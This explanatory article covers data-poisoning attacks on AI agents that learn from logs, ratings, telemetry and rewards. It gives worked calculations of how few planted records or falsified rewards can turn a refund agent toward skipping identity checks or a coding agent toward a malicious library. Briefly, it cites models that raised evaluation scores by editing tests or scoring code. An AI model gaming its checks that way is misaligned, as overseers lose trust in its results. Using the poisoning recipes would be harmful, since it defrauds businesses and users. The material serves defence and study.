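# Adversaries who shape the data an AI agent uses to estimate its own impact

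## How an AI agent judges its own effect, and who can write to the record

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by choosing an action, observing what follows and choosing again. Most current agents use a large language model (LLM) to reason. An agent that handles many similar cases needs to find out whether its actions help, usually from a record: logs of past cases, customer ratings, written reviews, or telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces a computer system records about itself). The agent uses that record to form an impact estimate, an estimate of how much an action changes an outcome compared with not taking it.

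Much of the record comes from unvetted sources. Customers write the reviews, visitors generate the clicks, and client programs report their own errors. An attacker who wants the agent to favour a particular action can use this access to create a planted correlation, which is an association the attacker has put into the data between that action and good outcomes it does not cause. The attacker does this without giving the agent orders or changing its goal. An agent with a sensible goal and correct arithmetic then picks the harmful action because the false records make it look better.

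### From averages to causes

The simplest impact estimate is a difference of averages. The agent groups the logged cases into arms, one for each action it took, and subtracts one arm's average outcome from another's. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM agents at YouTube that make comparisons of this kind. The agents propose changes to the model that ranks videos, and one of them searches user logs for ideas about what that model should treat as a reward. It hypothesized that shared videos yield higher watch time, and supported this by comparing the average watch times of shared and unshared videos. This is an easy and useful way to find ideas. But people tend to share videos they already like, so the comparison can't show what would happen if more videos were shared.

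What the agent would like to know is the average treatment effect. Write Y(1) for the outcome a case would have if the agent took the action, and Y(0) for the outcome the same case would have if it did not. The average treatment effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all cases. Each case reveals only one of its two outcomes, so the agent has to let other cases stand in for the missing one. With Z = 1 for cases that received the action and Z = 0 for the rest, the difference of averages splits into two parts:

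E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Z = 1] + ( E[Y(0) | Z = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0] ).

The part before the plus sign is the real effect among the cases that received the action. The bracket is the gap that would have existed between the two arms if nobody had acted. A confounder is a factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. When there is one, the bracket is usually not zero.

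Confounding can reverse a conclusion even without an attacker. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) works through a classic example, a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones.

| Successful treatments | Open surgery | Small puncture |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |

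The puncture looks better overall, but open surgery did better on both smaller and larger stones. Stone size is the confounder, because larger stones are harder to treat by either method. Surgeons used open surgery on 77% of patients with larger stones but only 24% of those with smaller ones, so the puncture was used mostly on easier cases.

The remedy is to adjust for the kind of case, here stone size, by comparing the treatments within each size and then averaging the two comparisons according to how common each size is among all 700 patients. That gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the puncture, almost exactly the reverse of the crude figures. When cases differ in many features, analysts often use the propensity, which is the probability that a given kind of case receives the action. They also need overlap, meaning that each kind of case appears often enough both with the action and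 without it. If no patient with a large stone had ever had a puncture, analysts could not tell from the data how such patients would have fared with one. Adjustment also corrects only for confounders that someone recorded.

A randomised trial avoids that last limit. If chance decides which cases receive the action, the two groups contain the same mix of cases on average, in both recorded and unrecorded respects, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. At YouTube, a second LLM agent manages these trials. Once a day it ranks the candidate changes, sends the promising ones to live experiments on users and stops the ones that perform poorly. Randomisation determines which cases receive the action, but it doesn't guarantee that the outcome in the log is the one that occurred.

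### Rewards and remembered runs

Some agents never make an explicit comparison. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after it acts and shifts towards the actions that have scored well. The YouTube ranking model learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the long-run value of ranking order a in situation s (the user and the candidate videos). It learns this function from rewards that engineers construct from users' behaviour in a session. The difference between the Q values of two actions amounts to an impact estimate, even if the system never reports it. Anyone who can generate user behaviour can influence that estimate through the rewards.

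LLM agents have also begun to learn from an experience memory, a store of past runs or of lessons drawn from them, which the agent reads before acting again. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists several such systems: Reflexion keeps written reflections after failed attempts, ExpeL extracts insights from earlier runs, and ReasoningBank draws strategies from successes and failures. The YouTube agents share an "Experiment Journal" of past configurations and their results. In these systems, the language model itself estimates its effect by reading text, which may be a poor guide to causes. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent fails at step 15 of a task, the decision that caused the failure may have come at step 3.

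Confounding also occurs in these memories. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent doing simulated household chores. When the chore is to heat something, the agent's memory retrieves past runs that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right move. The agent learns to go to the microwave whenever its memory mentions one, although the mention isn't what makes the move right. In the paper's tests on such chores, adding the A-Mem memory system to Qwen3.6-27B raised accuracy from about 52% to 76%. On queries designed to trigger false patterns whose common cause was missing from the data, it also raised the rate of reasoning from those patterns from about 7% to 62%. The proposed explanation is that a memory good at finding relevant entries is equally good at finding misleading ones, because the same process matches both. A false entry also remains available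 for later tasks, and when the agent acts on it, that run enters memory as further evidence.

An agent can therefore misjudge its own effect even when its data is accurate. *CauProphet* (2026), which presents an agent designed to build up causal knowledge from experience, treats LLM agents as needing to distinguish observed associations from the changes an action would cause whenever they choose actions. An attacker who can write to the record adds a separate source of error. In the formulas above, Y was the outcome that occurred. After an attack, the Y in the log may be a different number, and adjusting for the kind of case won't necessarily recover the true value.

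### A refund agent and its clean log

A made-up example illustrates what an attacker has to do. An online shop runs an agent that decides refund requests. Before paying, the agent can check the customer's identity or skip the check, and it counts a case as good if the case ends without a complaint. Its log holds 1,000 cases with the check, 70% of which ended without a complaint, and 1,000 cases without it, 60% of which did. The example assumes that both groups have the same mix of customers and purchases, so there is no confounding.

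The estimated impact of skipping the check is then 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, a drop of ten percentage points, so the agent should keep checking. Fraudsters, who claim refunds that belong to other people, want the check skipped. They can't access the agent's instructions, but they can file refund requests like anyone else, and every request becomes a record.

### What the attacker can do, see and know

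The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For planted correlations, four questions cover most of what matters about the attacker.

An attacker may be able to add, alter, delete or withhold records. Adding them is easiest, because most systems that learn from the public accept new records from it. An append attack adds records and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, studies append attackers who choose plausible-looking records to move a reported treatment effect in a particular direction, within a limit on the total and further limits on each source of data. Altering records normally takes some access to the system that stores them, but an attacker can write part of a log without breaking into it. *Agentic Cloud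 Decoys* (2026), on AI agents that investigate break-ins to cloud storage, observes that outsiders choose the names of stored objects, the parameters of requests and the strings by which client programs identify themselves, all of which a careful provider logs word for word. Experimenters have also planted false entries in the telemetry that working agents read.

Deleting records requires even more access, and it can be very effective. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) consider an attacker who only reweights genuine observations. The attacker gives each one a weight (0 deletes it, 1 keeps it, 2 or more duplicates it) under a budget for the total number of changes. The victim is a Bayesian decision-maker, who updates a prior belief with the data and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The attacker therefore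 only has to reverse which of two actions has the higher expected utility, and removing a handful of observations can be enough. Withholding a record has a similar effect and needs no access, as when a customer with a real grievance doesn't complain. For all of these methods, how much the attacker can achieve depends on the contamination share, ε, the fraction of records in a data set or in one arm that the attacker controls.

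To plant a false correlation, adversaries need to know which action the agent took, because they have to attach good outcomes to one action and not to the other. If they spread false good outcomes evenly over both arms of the refund log, they would narrow the gap between the arms but never reverse it. Anyone who requests a refund notices whether the agent asked for identification, so the fraudsters can complain only when it did. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, imagine a similar attack on an AI travel agent that learns from ratings. A network of automated accounts gives five stars only when the agent picks a certain overpriced scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one.

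Attackers differ in how much they know about the agent's estimator. Naveiro and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the statistical model and the victim's utility function. NIST calls this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows next to nothing about the system, and grey-box attacks fall in between. White-box assumptions are strong, and researchers use them mainly to find the worst case. Full knowledge lets an attacker choose the few records that matter most, but it's hardly necessary if the agent simply compares averages. The fraudsters need only guess that complaints count against whatever the agent did.

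Making false records takes accounts, purchases or time, and a rational attacker will spend up to the value of the wrong decision. For the fraudsters, that value includes every later refund that goes through unchecked, so a campaign that loses money on each planted case may still be profitable overall.

Zhang and colleagues give another hypothetical example, in which the attacker aims to spread malicious software. A coding agent chooses Python libraries using telemetry on how often code that uses each library runs successfully. The attacker tampers with both sides of the comparison, reporting false failures for secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one. The agent calculates that the malicious library is more reliable and recommends it to later users. Measuring successful runs also helps the attacker, because a library that steals data can run without errors, so some of the successes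 in the log might be true.

### Prompt injection, reward hacking and noise

The falsified telemetry differs from prompt injection because it contains no instructions for the coding agent. LLMs receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a third party can inject commands through a web page or an email. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes the typical case as one in which the model misinterprets the attacker's data as an instruction and follows it instead of the user's task. A planted correlation can mislead the model even when it correctly treats every entry as data, and a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect it. Attackers can also combine the two methods. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers false or misleading information and adds that the planted content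 may also include prompt injections.

In reward hacking, the agent itself exploits the measure of its success, whereas a planted correlation is the work of an outsider, and the agent may be using the corrupted measure in good faith. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent's discovery of an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A NIST piece on cheating in AI evaluations gives an example in which models raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. The usual repairs, such as rewriting the reward or closing loopholes in the environment, don't by themselves stop outsiders from writing to the record. The two problems are close in what Zhang and colleagues call feedback gaming, where the agent pursues its reward but an attacker supplies it, using automated accounts that reward permissive answers and penalise refusals until the agent leans towards compliance.

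Ordinary noise can also mislead an agent, particularly one that draws a lasting lesson from a single run, which is the subject of *Lessons from Luck*. But noise has no preferred direction, and the error it causes shrinks as data accumulate. In the refund log, the standard error of the ten-point gap is about 2.1 points, so chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that size. With 10,000 cases in each arm, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points. If fraudsters supply a steady fraction of the cases, the error they introduce stays the same size as the log grows, while the agent's calculated margin of error shrinks.

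## What statistical theory says about a log that is partly false

Statisticians have studied partly false data since the 1960s, in a field called robust statistics. Much of it deals with accidents such as gross recording errors, but the results also apply to deliberate attacks because they allow the false records to take any value. A defender can use them to work out how far a given share of false records can shift an estimate, and when no method of calculation can correct the shift.

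### Two models of contamination

Peter Huber's contamination model, from 1964, treats the log as a mixture:

P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ.

The agent observes records drawn from a distribution P. Each record comes from Q with probability ε, the contamination share, and otherwise from P₀, the distribution of genuine records. Q can be any distribution the attacker chooses. The attacker only adds records, and chooses Q without seeing the genuine ones.

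*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines a harsher alternative, the strong contamination model. The attacker inspects n genuine records and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary records. According to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025), this model has become standard in recent work on high-dimensional statistics.

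Fraudsters who file refund requests are closer to Huber's attacker, because they can add cases but can't delete anyone else's. An employee who can edit the database fits the strong model.

### The price of reversing the refund comparison

In the refund log, 70% of the checked cases and 60% of the skipped-check cases were good. Suppose fraudsters add complaint-free cases to the skipped-check arm until they make up a share ε_a of it. If the arm's genuine mean is μ, its recorded mean becomes

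(1 − ε_a)μ + ε_a = μ + ε_a(1 − μ).

With μ = 0.60, the recorded mean reaches 0.70 when ε_a is 0.25. An arm with 1,000 genuine cases therefore overtakes the other arm once 334 records are added to it. Those additions make up 14.3% of all records in the enlarged log.

Now suppose the shop has rarely skipped the check. Its log holds 100 skipped-check cases, 60 of them good, and 1,900 checked cases, 70% of them good. The fraudsters' records must still make up a quarter of the skipped-check arm, but that now takes only 34 additions, 1.7% of all records. In general, lifting an arm of n cases from mean μ to a target t takes n(t − μ)/(1 − t) planted successes, so the number needed is proportional to the size of the arm. Rarely tried actions therefore take the fewest planted successes to falsify, and a new action is a good target because it always starts out rare.

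Fraudsters could also add complaints to the checked arm, and the table compares the two routes.

| Genuine log | Planted records | Number needed | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 skipped, 1,000 checked | Successes in the skipped arm | 334 | 14.3% |
| 1,000 skipped, 1,000 checked | Complaints in the checked arm | 167 | 7.7% |
| 100 skipped, 1,900 checked | Successes in the skipped arm | 34 | 1.7% |
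| 100 skipped, 1,900 checked | Complaints in the checked arm | 317 | 13.7% |

When the arms are the same size, an adversary needs fewer false complaints than false successes to shift the comparison, because a failure lowers a fairly high average by more than a success raises it. When one arm is tiny, the difference in size far outweighs this advantage.

These figures all assume that the attacker chooses which arm a planted record joins. A client program that reports its own telemetry can choose, as can someone who picks which product to review. In the refund case, the agent decides whom to check. If it treats fraudsters' requests like any others, fraudsters who complain only after a check need about 200 requests, 9.1% of all records, whether the arms are equal or unequal in size. When an agent assigns its own actions and logs the assignments itself, attackers can no longer use fewer planted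 records by targeting a rare arm.

### Estimators that limit the damage

Robust estimators help most with outcomes that can take a wide range of values, such as the number of hours a case stays open. An attacker can move the mean of such an outcome as far as they like by planting one record with a large enough value. Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, which *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) defines as the largest share of erroneous data an estimator can tolerate without being driven to the edge of its possible range. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

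The median resists planted values because it uses only the order of the records. If an attacker plants 100 of 1,000 records and gives them all enormous values, the median is about the 500th smallest of the 900 genuine records, near their 56th percentile. If the genuine data follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ, the attack moves the estimate by about 0.14σ. Making the planted values even larger doesn't move it further.

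Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give an explicit guarantee for Gaussian data in Huber's model. With probability at least 95%, the median's error is at most about

2.57σ(1.36/√n + ε),

provided both terms in the bracket are small. Only the first term in the bracket, the sampling error, shrinks as records accumulate. With 1% contamination, the bound is about 0.061σ at 10,000 records and 0.029σ at a million. It never falls below 0.026σ.

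No estimator can remove that floor, though a better one might lower the constant. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this with two bell curves whose means differ by an amount of order εσ. The attacker can design a contaminating distribution for each curve so that the two mixtures are identical. An analyst with infinitely many records would know the mixture perfectly and still couldn't tell which curve was genuine.

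For skewed data, such as money lost per refund, the median differs from the mean, which is what the agent wants, even when nobody has tampered with the records. A trimmed mean stays closer because it discards a fixed fraction of the records at each end and averages the rest. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) analyses a variant of this method.

1. Split the records into two halves.
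2. In one half, find a low and a high cutoff, leaving a set fraction of records beyond each.
3. In the other half, replace any value beyond a cutoff with the cutoff itself.
4. Average the second half.

A planted record now counts as no more extreme than the nearest cutoff. The attacker can shift the cutoffs only a little, because they depend on the rank order of the records in the first half. For 1% contamination, 10,000 records in each half and 95% confidence, the prescribed fraction is about 8.5% at each end, well above the contamination rate.

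Lugosi and Mendelson assume only that the genuine data have a finite variance, σ², and they let the attacker see and change records. Their error bound is a constant times σ(√ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The √ε term makes this bound much weaker than one proportional to ε. At 1% contamination, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, which is ten times as large, ignoring constants.

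This error is also unavoidable without stronger assumptions, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the outcome is σ/√ε in a share ε/2 of cases, −σ/√ε in another ε/2, and zero in the rest. If ε is 1%, one case in 200 has an outcome of +10σ. An attacker who overwrites those few cases with zeros shifts the mean by 0.05σ and leaves data that could easily have come from a genuine distribution without large gains. An attacker can also add a few false large gains, which can pass for the rare large gains of a distribution that really has them. An agent that measures money is exposed to this because a few large losses may determine whether an action is profitable. If the genuine data have tails as thin as a Gaussian's, even if the distribution has a different shape, the trimmed mean's error improves to order ε√log(1/ε).

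Estimation is harder when an agent tracks several outcomes at once, as many do. Diakonikolas and Kane note that taking the median of each outcome separately can leave a total error of order ε√d for d outcomes, because small errors on every outcome add up. Planted records may also look ordinary individually but all shift the estimate in the same direction. The usual remedy is filtering. *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar, 2019) sets out a version with these steps.

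1. Compute the mean of the records and their covariance matrix, which describes how the outcomes vary together.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most. A direction here is a weighted combination of outcomes.
3. If the variance in that direction is below 32 times an upper limit supplied in advance for the genuine data, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, score each record by its squared distance from the mean in that direction.
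5. Remove one record at random, with probability proportional to its score, and start again.

The method works because false records that shift the mean also inflate the variance. If a share ε of the records sits at distance D from the genuine mean, it moves the mean by εD and adds roughly εD² to the variance. At 1% contamination, a shift of half a standard deviation requires D = 50σ, which adds about 25σ² to the variance and is easy to notice. A shift of 0.1σ requires D = 10σ, which only doubles the variance. An attacker who wants to stay within a constant multiple of the normal variance can therefore shift the mean by at most the order of σ√ε. The filter also removes some genuine records, but the planted records that do real damage have the highest scores.

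*Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) puts the filter's error at order √ε + √(d log d/n) when the genuine covariance has a known bound. The error from planted records, the √ε term, does not grow with the number of outcomes, d. Before the first such algorithms appeared in 2016, the fast methods had errors of order √(εd).

### Yes/no outcomes and the range of possible truths

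None of these methods helps the refund agent, because its outcomes are all zeros and ones, and a planted 1 is identical to a genuine 1. If more than half the cases in an arm are good, its median is 1, so both arms have the same median. Lugosi and Mendelson's cutoffs would be 0 and 1, so clipping would change nothing. Filtering detects excess variance, but this attack lowers the variance. A yes/no outcome with mean p has variance p(1 − p), so raising the skipped-check arm from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers its variance from 0.24 to 0.21.

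The plain average is already about as robust as an estimator can be here, because no single record can contribute more than 1. What the agent can do is work out which true means are compatible with the log. Let m be the observed mean of an arm, p its genuine mean and q the mean of the planted records. Then

m = (1 − ε_a)p + ε_a q, so p = (m − ε_a q)/(1 − ε_a).

The agent doesn't know q, but q has to lie between 0 and 1. Setting q = 1 gives the lowest possible p and q = 0 gives the highest:

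(m − ε_a)/(1 − ε_a) ≤ p ≤ m/(1 − ε_a),

with both ends cut off at 0 and 1. If ε_a is only an upper limit on the planted share, the same range applies, since a smaller share gives a narrower range inside it.

After the attack on the rare arm, 94 of its 134 cases are good, so m is about 0.70. If the agent knows that at most 26% of the arm is planted, the genuine mean is between 0.60 and 0.95. The checked arm's mean is 0.70. Skipping the check might therefore lower the share of good cases by as much as ten percentage points or raise it by as much as 25, so the agent can't tell whether skipping helps or hurts.

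If 70% of the outcomes logged for an arm are good, the records could all be genuine. The arm could also have a true rate of 60%, with a quarter of its records planted as good outcomes, because 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70. Both cases produce exactly the same distribution of zeros and ones, so a million records of the same quality would be no better than a thousand for telling them apart.

The range comes from the 1992 working paper by Horowitz and Manski, published in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They prove that the range is tight, meaning that every value inside it is possible unless the analyst has further information. They also consider errors that may depend on what the genuine record contained, as when an insider overwrites chosen complaints. The range then widens to m ± ε_a, or about 0.44 to 0.96 for the rare arm.

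An append attack can't fake a long run of identical outcomes. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) shows that such a run is informative even when ε is unknown, provided it is below one half. Genuine complaints stay in the log whatever the fraudsters add. If an arm of 1,000 cases has no complaints, the paper's formula puts its genuine complaint rate at no more than about 1.5%, with 95% confidence, but most useful actions fail more often than that.

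Grouping records by source can also make robust methods useful again. If each client program reports the results of m runs, and genuine clients all have the same success rate, a planted client with a perfect score stands out, so the attacker has to make its score less extreme. Cho and colleagues derive an error rate in which the part due to contamination falls roughly as 1/√m. But real clients differ in their success rates, and an attacker who can easily register new clients will have each one report a single run.

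### Adjusting for the kind of case

An agent that adjusts for confounders usually fits a regression, which predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of a case's features. One feature records whether the agent took the action, and its weight is the impact estimate. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) studies how well anyone can fit such a model when a share ε of the records is contaminated.

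Their mildest attacker falsifies only the outcomes, and only in randomly selected records. Even then, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the mean squared error in predicting the genuine outcomes is at least of order ε²σ². This is because fitting the regression amounts to estimating a mean when every case has the same features, so the lower bound for estimating a mean applies. They also give an efficient algorithm whose error comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound as the data grow, for any ε below one half. At one half the problem has no solution, because two rival models could each account for half the records, with no way to tell which is genuine.

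The guarantee fails if the attacker chooses which outcomes to falsify. Suppose the agent acts in a share ε of cases, and the outcome, measured without noise, is R if the action helps, −R if it harms, and 0 when the agent does nothing. An attacker who may falsify any share ε of the outcomes can reverse the sign of every outcome where the agent acted. The resulting log is identical to one in which the action has the opposite effect. Chen, Koehler and colleagues conclude that the mean squared error is then at least of order εR². For ε = 5%, the typical error goes from roughly 0.05σ to 0.22R, constants aside, and measuring outcomes more precisely doesn't reduce this larger error.

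The same thing happens when the corrupted records are chosen at random but the attacker can change their features as well as their outcomes. The attacker relabels cases without the action as cases with it, and gives them the opposite outcome from the real ones. Half the records labeled as having the action may then show one outcome and half the other. This attacker is in nearly the same position as one who adds records and chooses which action each one describes.

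*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) gives a more encouraging result. Statisticians have long known that one record with extreme values in both its features and its outcome can throw standard robust regressions off by any amount. Pensia, Jog and Loh filter the features first, then run a standard robust regression on what remains. Under their assumptions, the error is nearly as low as possible, even when an attacker corrupts both features and outcomes.

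The two papers don't conflict, because Pensia and colleagues assume that the features are fairly evenly spread. Their guarantee requires a feature's fourth moment (the average of its fourth power) to be at most a modest multiple of its squared second moment. For a feature that is 1 when the agent acts and 0 otherwise, the fourth moment is 2 times the squared second moment if the agent acts half the time and 20 times if it acts in 5% of cases. The condition is therefore harder to meet for an action the agent rarely tries.

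When overlap is weak, adjustment can even reduce the number of false records an attack needs. Suppose half of all refund requests in the shop example concern expensive goods, and the agent's 100 skipped-check cases include only ten of these and 90 for cheap goods. In both groups, 60% of the skipped cases and 70% of the checked cases ended well. If the agent adjusts for price, the ten expensive cases carry half the weight of the skipped-check estimate. Ten planted successes among them raise that group's mean from 0.60 to 0.80 and the adjusted estimate to just over 0.70, enough to make skipping the check look better. The fraudsters needed 34 to do the same to the crude comparison.

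The agent should therefore count the records in the smallest group that has a large weight, rather than in the whole log. The crude comparison is still not a better choice, because it leaves the agent open to ordinary confounding. Experiments are needed to measure how far an attack can move established causal estimators.

### What a defender has to know in advance

The calculations above all need a limit on the contamination share ε, and that limit has to come from outside the log. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) points out that ε cannot be estimated from the data when Q may be anything. For example, the refund arm's 70% fits a planted share of zero and a planted share of a quarter equally well. Tests for planted records can help only with some assumption about how those records differ from genuine ones.

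An agent can still compute a good estimate without knowing ε. The median requires no such input, and Chen, Gao and Ren construct other estimators that reach the best possible rate without it. The trouble comes when the agent needs a margin of error. For Gaussian data, Luo and Gao show that the shortest reliable confidence interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε if ε is known. If the analyst knows only that ε is somewhere between zero and 5%, the length is of order

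1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

An analyst who suspects contamination needs exponentially more data for the same precision, even if every record in the log is genuine. With a million records, the usual rate of 1/√n is 0.001, while the slower rate of 1/√log n is about 0.27.

The problem is worse for yes/no outcomes. Cho and colleagues give an example in which 10% of a log's records are ones. The records may all be genuine, or the true rate may be zero and all the ones planted. An analyst who can't rule out either possibility has to report an interval at least 0.1 wide, however large the sample.

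Precision is lost even when the attacker is weaker. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, consider an attacker who can shift the records' means but can't control the random measurement noise added afterwards. If both ε and the noise level are unknown, no reliable interval can be shorter than order σ/n^(1/8), which is about 0.18σ for a million records. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds that a substantial loss of precision is unavoidable when estimating many outcomes at once.

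An upper limit on the share of false entries is enough. Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator works with any figure at or above the true share, though its guarantee loosens as the figure rises. Filtering also needs an upper limit on the variance of the genuine entries, which a defender could estimate from records that predate the attack or come from a trusted source.

However, the limit has to hold for the arm, because a strict limit on the whole log may barely constrain the estimate for a rare action. Suppose the shop is confident that at most 2% of its 2,034 records are planted. That allows 40 false records, and all 40 could be in the skipped-check arm, where they would make up 30% of the 134 records. The mean of the genuine records in that arm could then be anything from 0.57 to 1.

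Horowitz and Manski quote a rule of thumb from the robust-statistics literature that routine data contain 1% to 10% gross errors. The rule is a poor guide to how much of a log an attacker might falsify, because it describes accidental errors and an attacker isn't limited to the rate at which those occur.

Their own worked example, the US household income survey for 1989, is a better model. In that survey, 4.5% of households gave no interview and at most another 7.6% gave incomplete answers. The Census Bureau filled the gaps with imputed incomes, so at most 12.1% of the records could be wrong in this way. That limit comes from counting the records that nobody had confirmed. In the recorded data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. The true share could be anywhere from 44.8% to 58.6% for households that did answer, and from 39.4% to 63.6% for all households, since the missing answers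 might differ systematically from the rest.

A shop could count in the same way. If it can vouch for the customers behind 114 of the 134 skipped-check cases, at most 20 cases are planted, or 15%. The range for the genuine mean then narrows to between 0.65 and 0.82, which still includes 0.70. The range is reliable only if the shop is right about those customers, and it could be wrong because fraudsters can take over old accounts.

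If each planted case takes a purchase and a verified payment card, a defender can also estimate how many an attacker could afford. This limits the number of false records rather than their share, so collecting more genuine cases can lower the share. If fraudsters can produce at most 34 cases, extending the skipped-check arm from 100 genuine cases to 1,000 cuts the planted share from 25% to about 3%. The extra cases help only if the fraudsters can't plant more as the arm grows.

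Some statisticians would prefer to report a robust estimate and leave ε out of it. Horowitz and Manski reject this on the ground that, without a limit on the share of errors, nobody can say how large the estimate's bias is, or even whether it is finite. They would report the range instead. An agent has to choose an action either way, but it often doesn't need a precise ε to do so. If an arm has a recorded mean m and its rival has a trustworthy mean t, the arm is certain to be better, apart from sampling error, as long as

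ε_a < (m − t)/(1 − t).

For an arm recorded at 0.90 against a rival at 0.70, the threshold is two thirds, so the defender only has to be sure that fraudsters didn't write most of the arm's records. For the falsified refund log, with 94 good cases out of 134, the threshold is about 0.5%, which a single planted record would exceed.

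## Theory of agents that keep learning while an attacker falsifies outcomes

The calculations so far assumed that the log was complete before the agent read it. An agent that keeps learning chooses actions based on its current estimates, and those actions determine which records it collects next. This helps an attacker because, once false records have made a good action look bad, the agent takes that action less often and collects fewer of the genuine records that would correct the mistake.

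### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

The standard model of such an agent is the multi-armed bandit. In each of T rounds, the agent picks one of K actions and sees a reward for that action only. Each action's rewards vary at random around a mean the agent doesn't know. The agent has to balance choosing the action with the best average so far against trying others it has sampled only a few times.

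Regret measures how well the agent manages this. An action's gap, Δ, is the best action's mean reward minus that action's mean reward, and regret is the sum of the chosen actions' gaps over all rounds. In the refund shop, the two success rates differ by 0.10, so each skipped check adds 0.10 to the regret. An agent that settled on skipping would have a regret of 0.10 × T. Good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T when nobody falsifies the rewards.

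One popular family of algorithms uses an upper confidence bound (UCB). For rewards between 0 and 1, the version called UCB1 takes the action with the largest value of

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the agent has taken that action. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries the action and creeps up while the agent neglects it, so UCB1 never abandons an action for good.

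Roughly, the agent stops choosing a worse action once twice that action's bonus is smaller than the gap Δ. Setting 2√(2 ln T / n) equal to Δ gives n = 8 ln T / Δ². Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that UCB1 takes a worse action at most this many times in expectation, plus a small constant. For a million rounds and a gap of 0.5, n is about 442. But the agent only sees reported rewards, so an attacker who can falsify them controls the gap in this formula.

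### Starving the better action of data

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can change the rewards an agent receives. In each round the agent picks an action, the attacker sees the action and its true reward, and the agent then receives whatever reward the attacker reports. The attacker wants the agent to take a target action that isn't the best one. The size of the attack is the total amount by which the reported rewards differ from the true ones. The attacker reports the target's rewards truthfully and lowers the rewards of every other action until that action's average falls below the target's.

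Suppose the refund agent runs UCB1 for a million rounds and the attacker wants it to skip the check. The attacker turns enough good outcomes into complaints that checked cases seem to end well 10% of the time instead of 70%. Unchecked cases still end well 60% of the time, so the apparent gap is 50 percentage points, and the agent checks about 442 customers. The attacker falsifies 60% of those outcomes, or about 265. The agent skips the check in the other 999,500 or more cases, and the attacker leaves those outcomes unchanged.

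Making the target look better would require far more falsified outcomes. To lift skipping from 60% to above 70%, the attacker would have to falsify at least one in ten of its outcomes, or about 100,000 in all, because the agent skips almost every time. The attacker also needs fewer falsified outcomes to make checking look much worse than skipping than to make it look slightly worse. If checking looked only ten points worse, the attacker might have to falsify about 2,200 outcomes, because the agent would go on checking up to 11,000 times before the difference was clear.

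These figures assume that the attacker knows the true means. Jun and colleagues drop that assumption by having the attacker work from the averages seen so far, with a safety margin for chance. They prove that, with high probability, an agent using their version of UCB takes the target action in all but

(K − 1)(2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀²)

rounds, where σ is the noise level of the rewards and Δ₀ is an extra margin the attacker chooses. The total cost is also of order log T. Going from a million rounds to a billion raises log T by only half, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes any other action shrinks towards zero.

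In simulations without an attack, UCB chose the worse of two actions 156 times in ten million rounds. Under attack, it chose that action in all but two rounds. Epsilon-greedy, which usually takes the action with the best average and occasionally picks one at random, chose the worse action 6 times in 10,000 rounds without an attack and 9,994 times with one.

The attacker in these results has a lot of access. Jun and colleagues note that large systems often select actions, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate components, and an attacker could alter the data as it passes between them. Fraudsters who file refund requests lack that access. They might flood the agent with complaints in its first week, but when it later tried checking again, most of the customers it checked would be genuine, and their outcomes would pull the average back up. To keep the agent on the wrong action,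 the fraudsters would have to keep filing 9.1% of all requests, the same share as in the fixed log.

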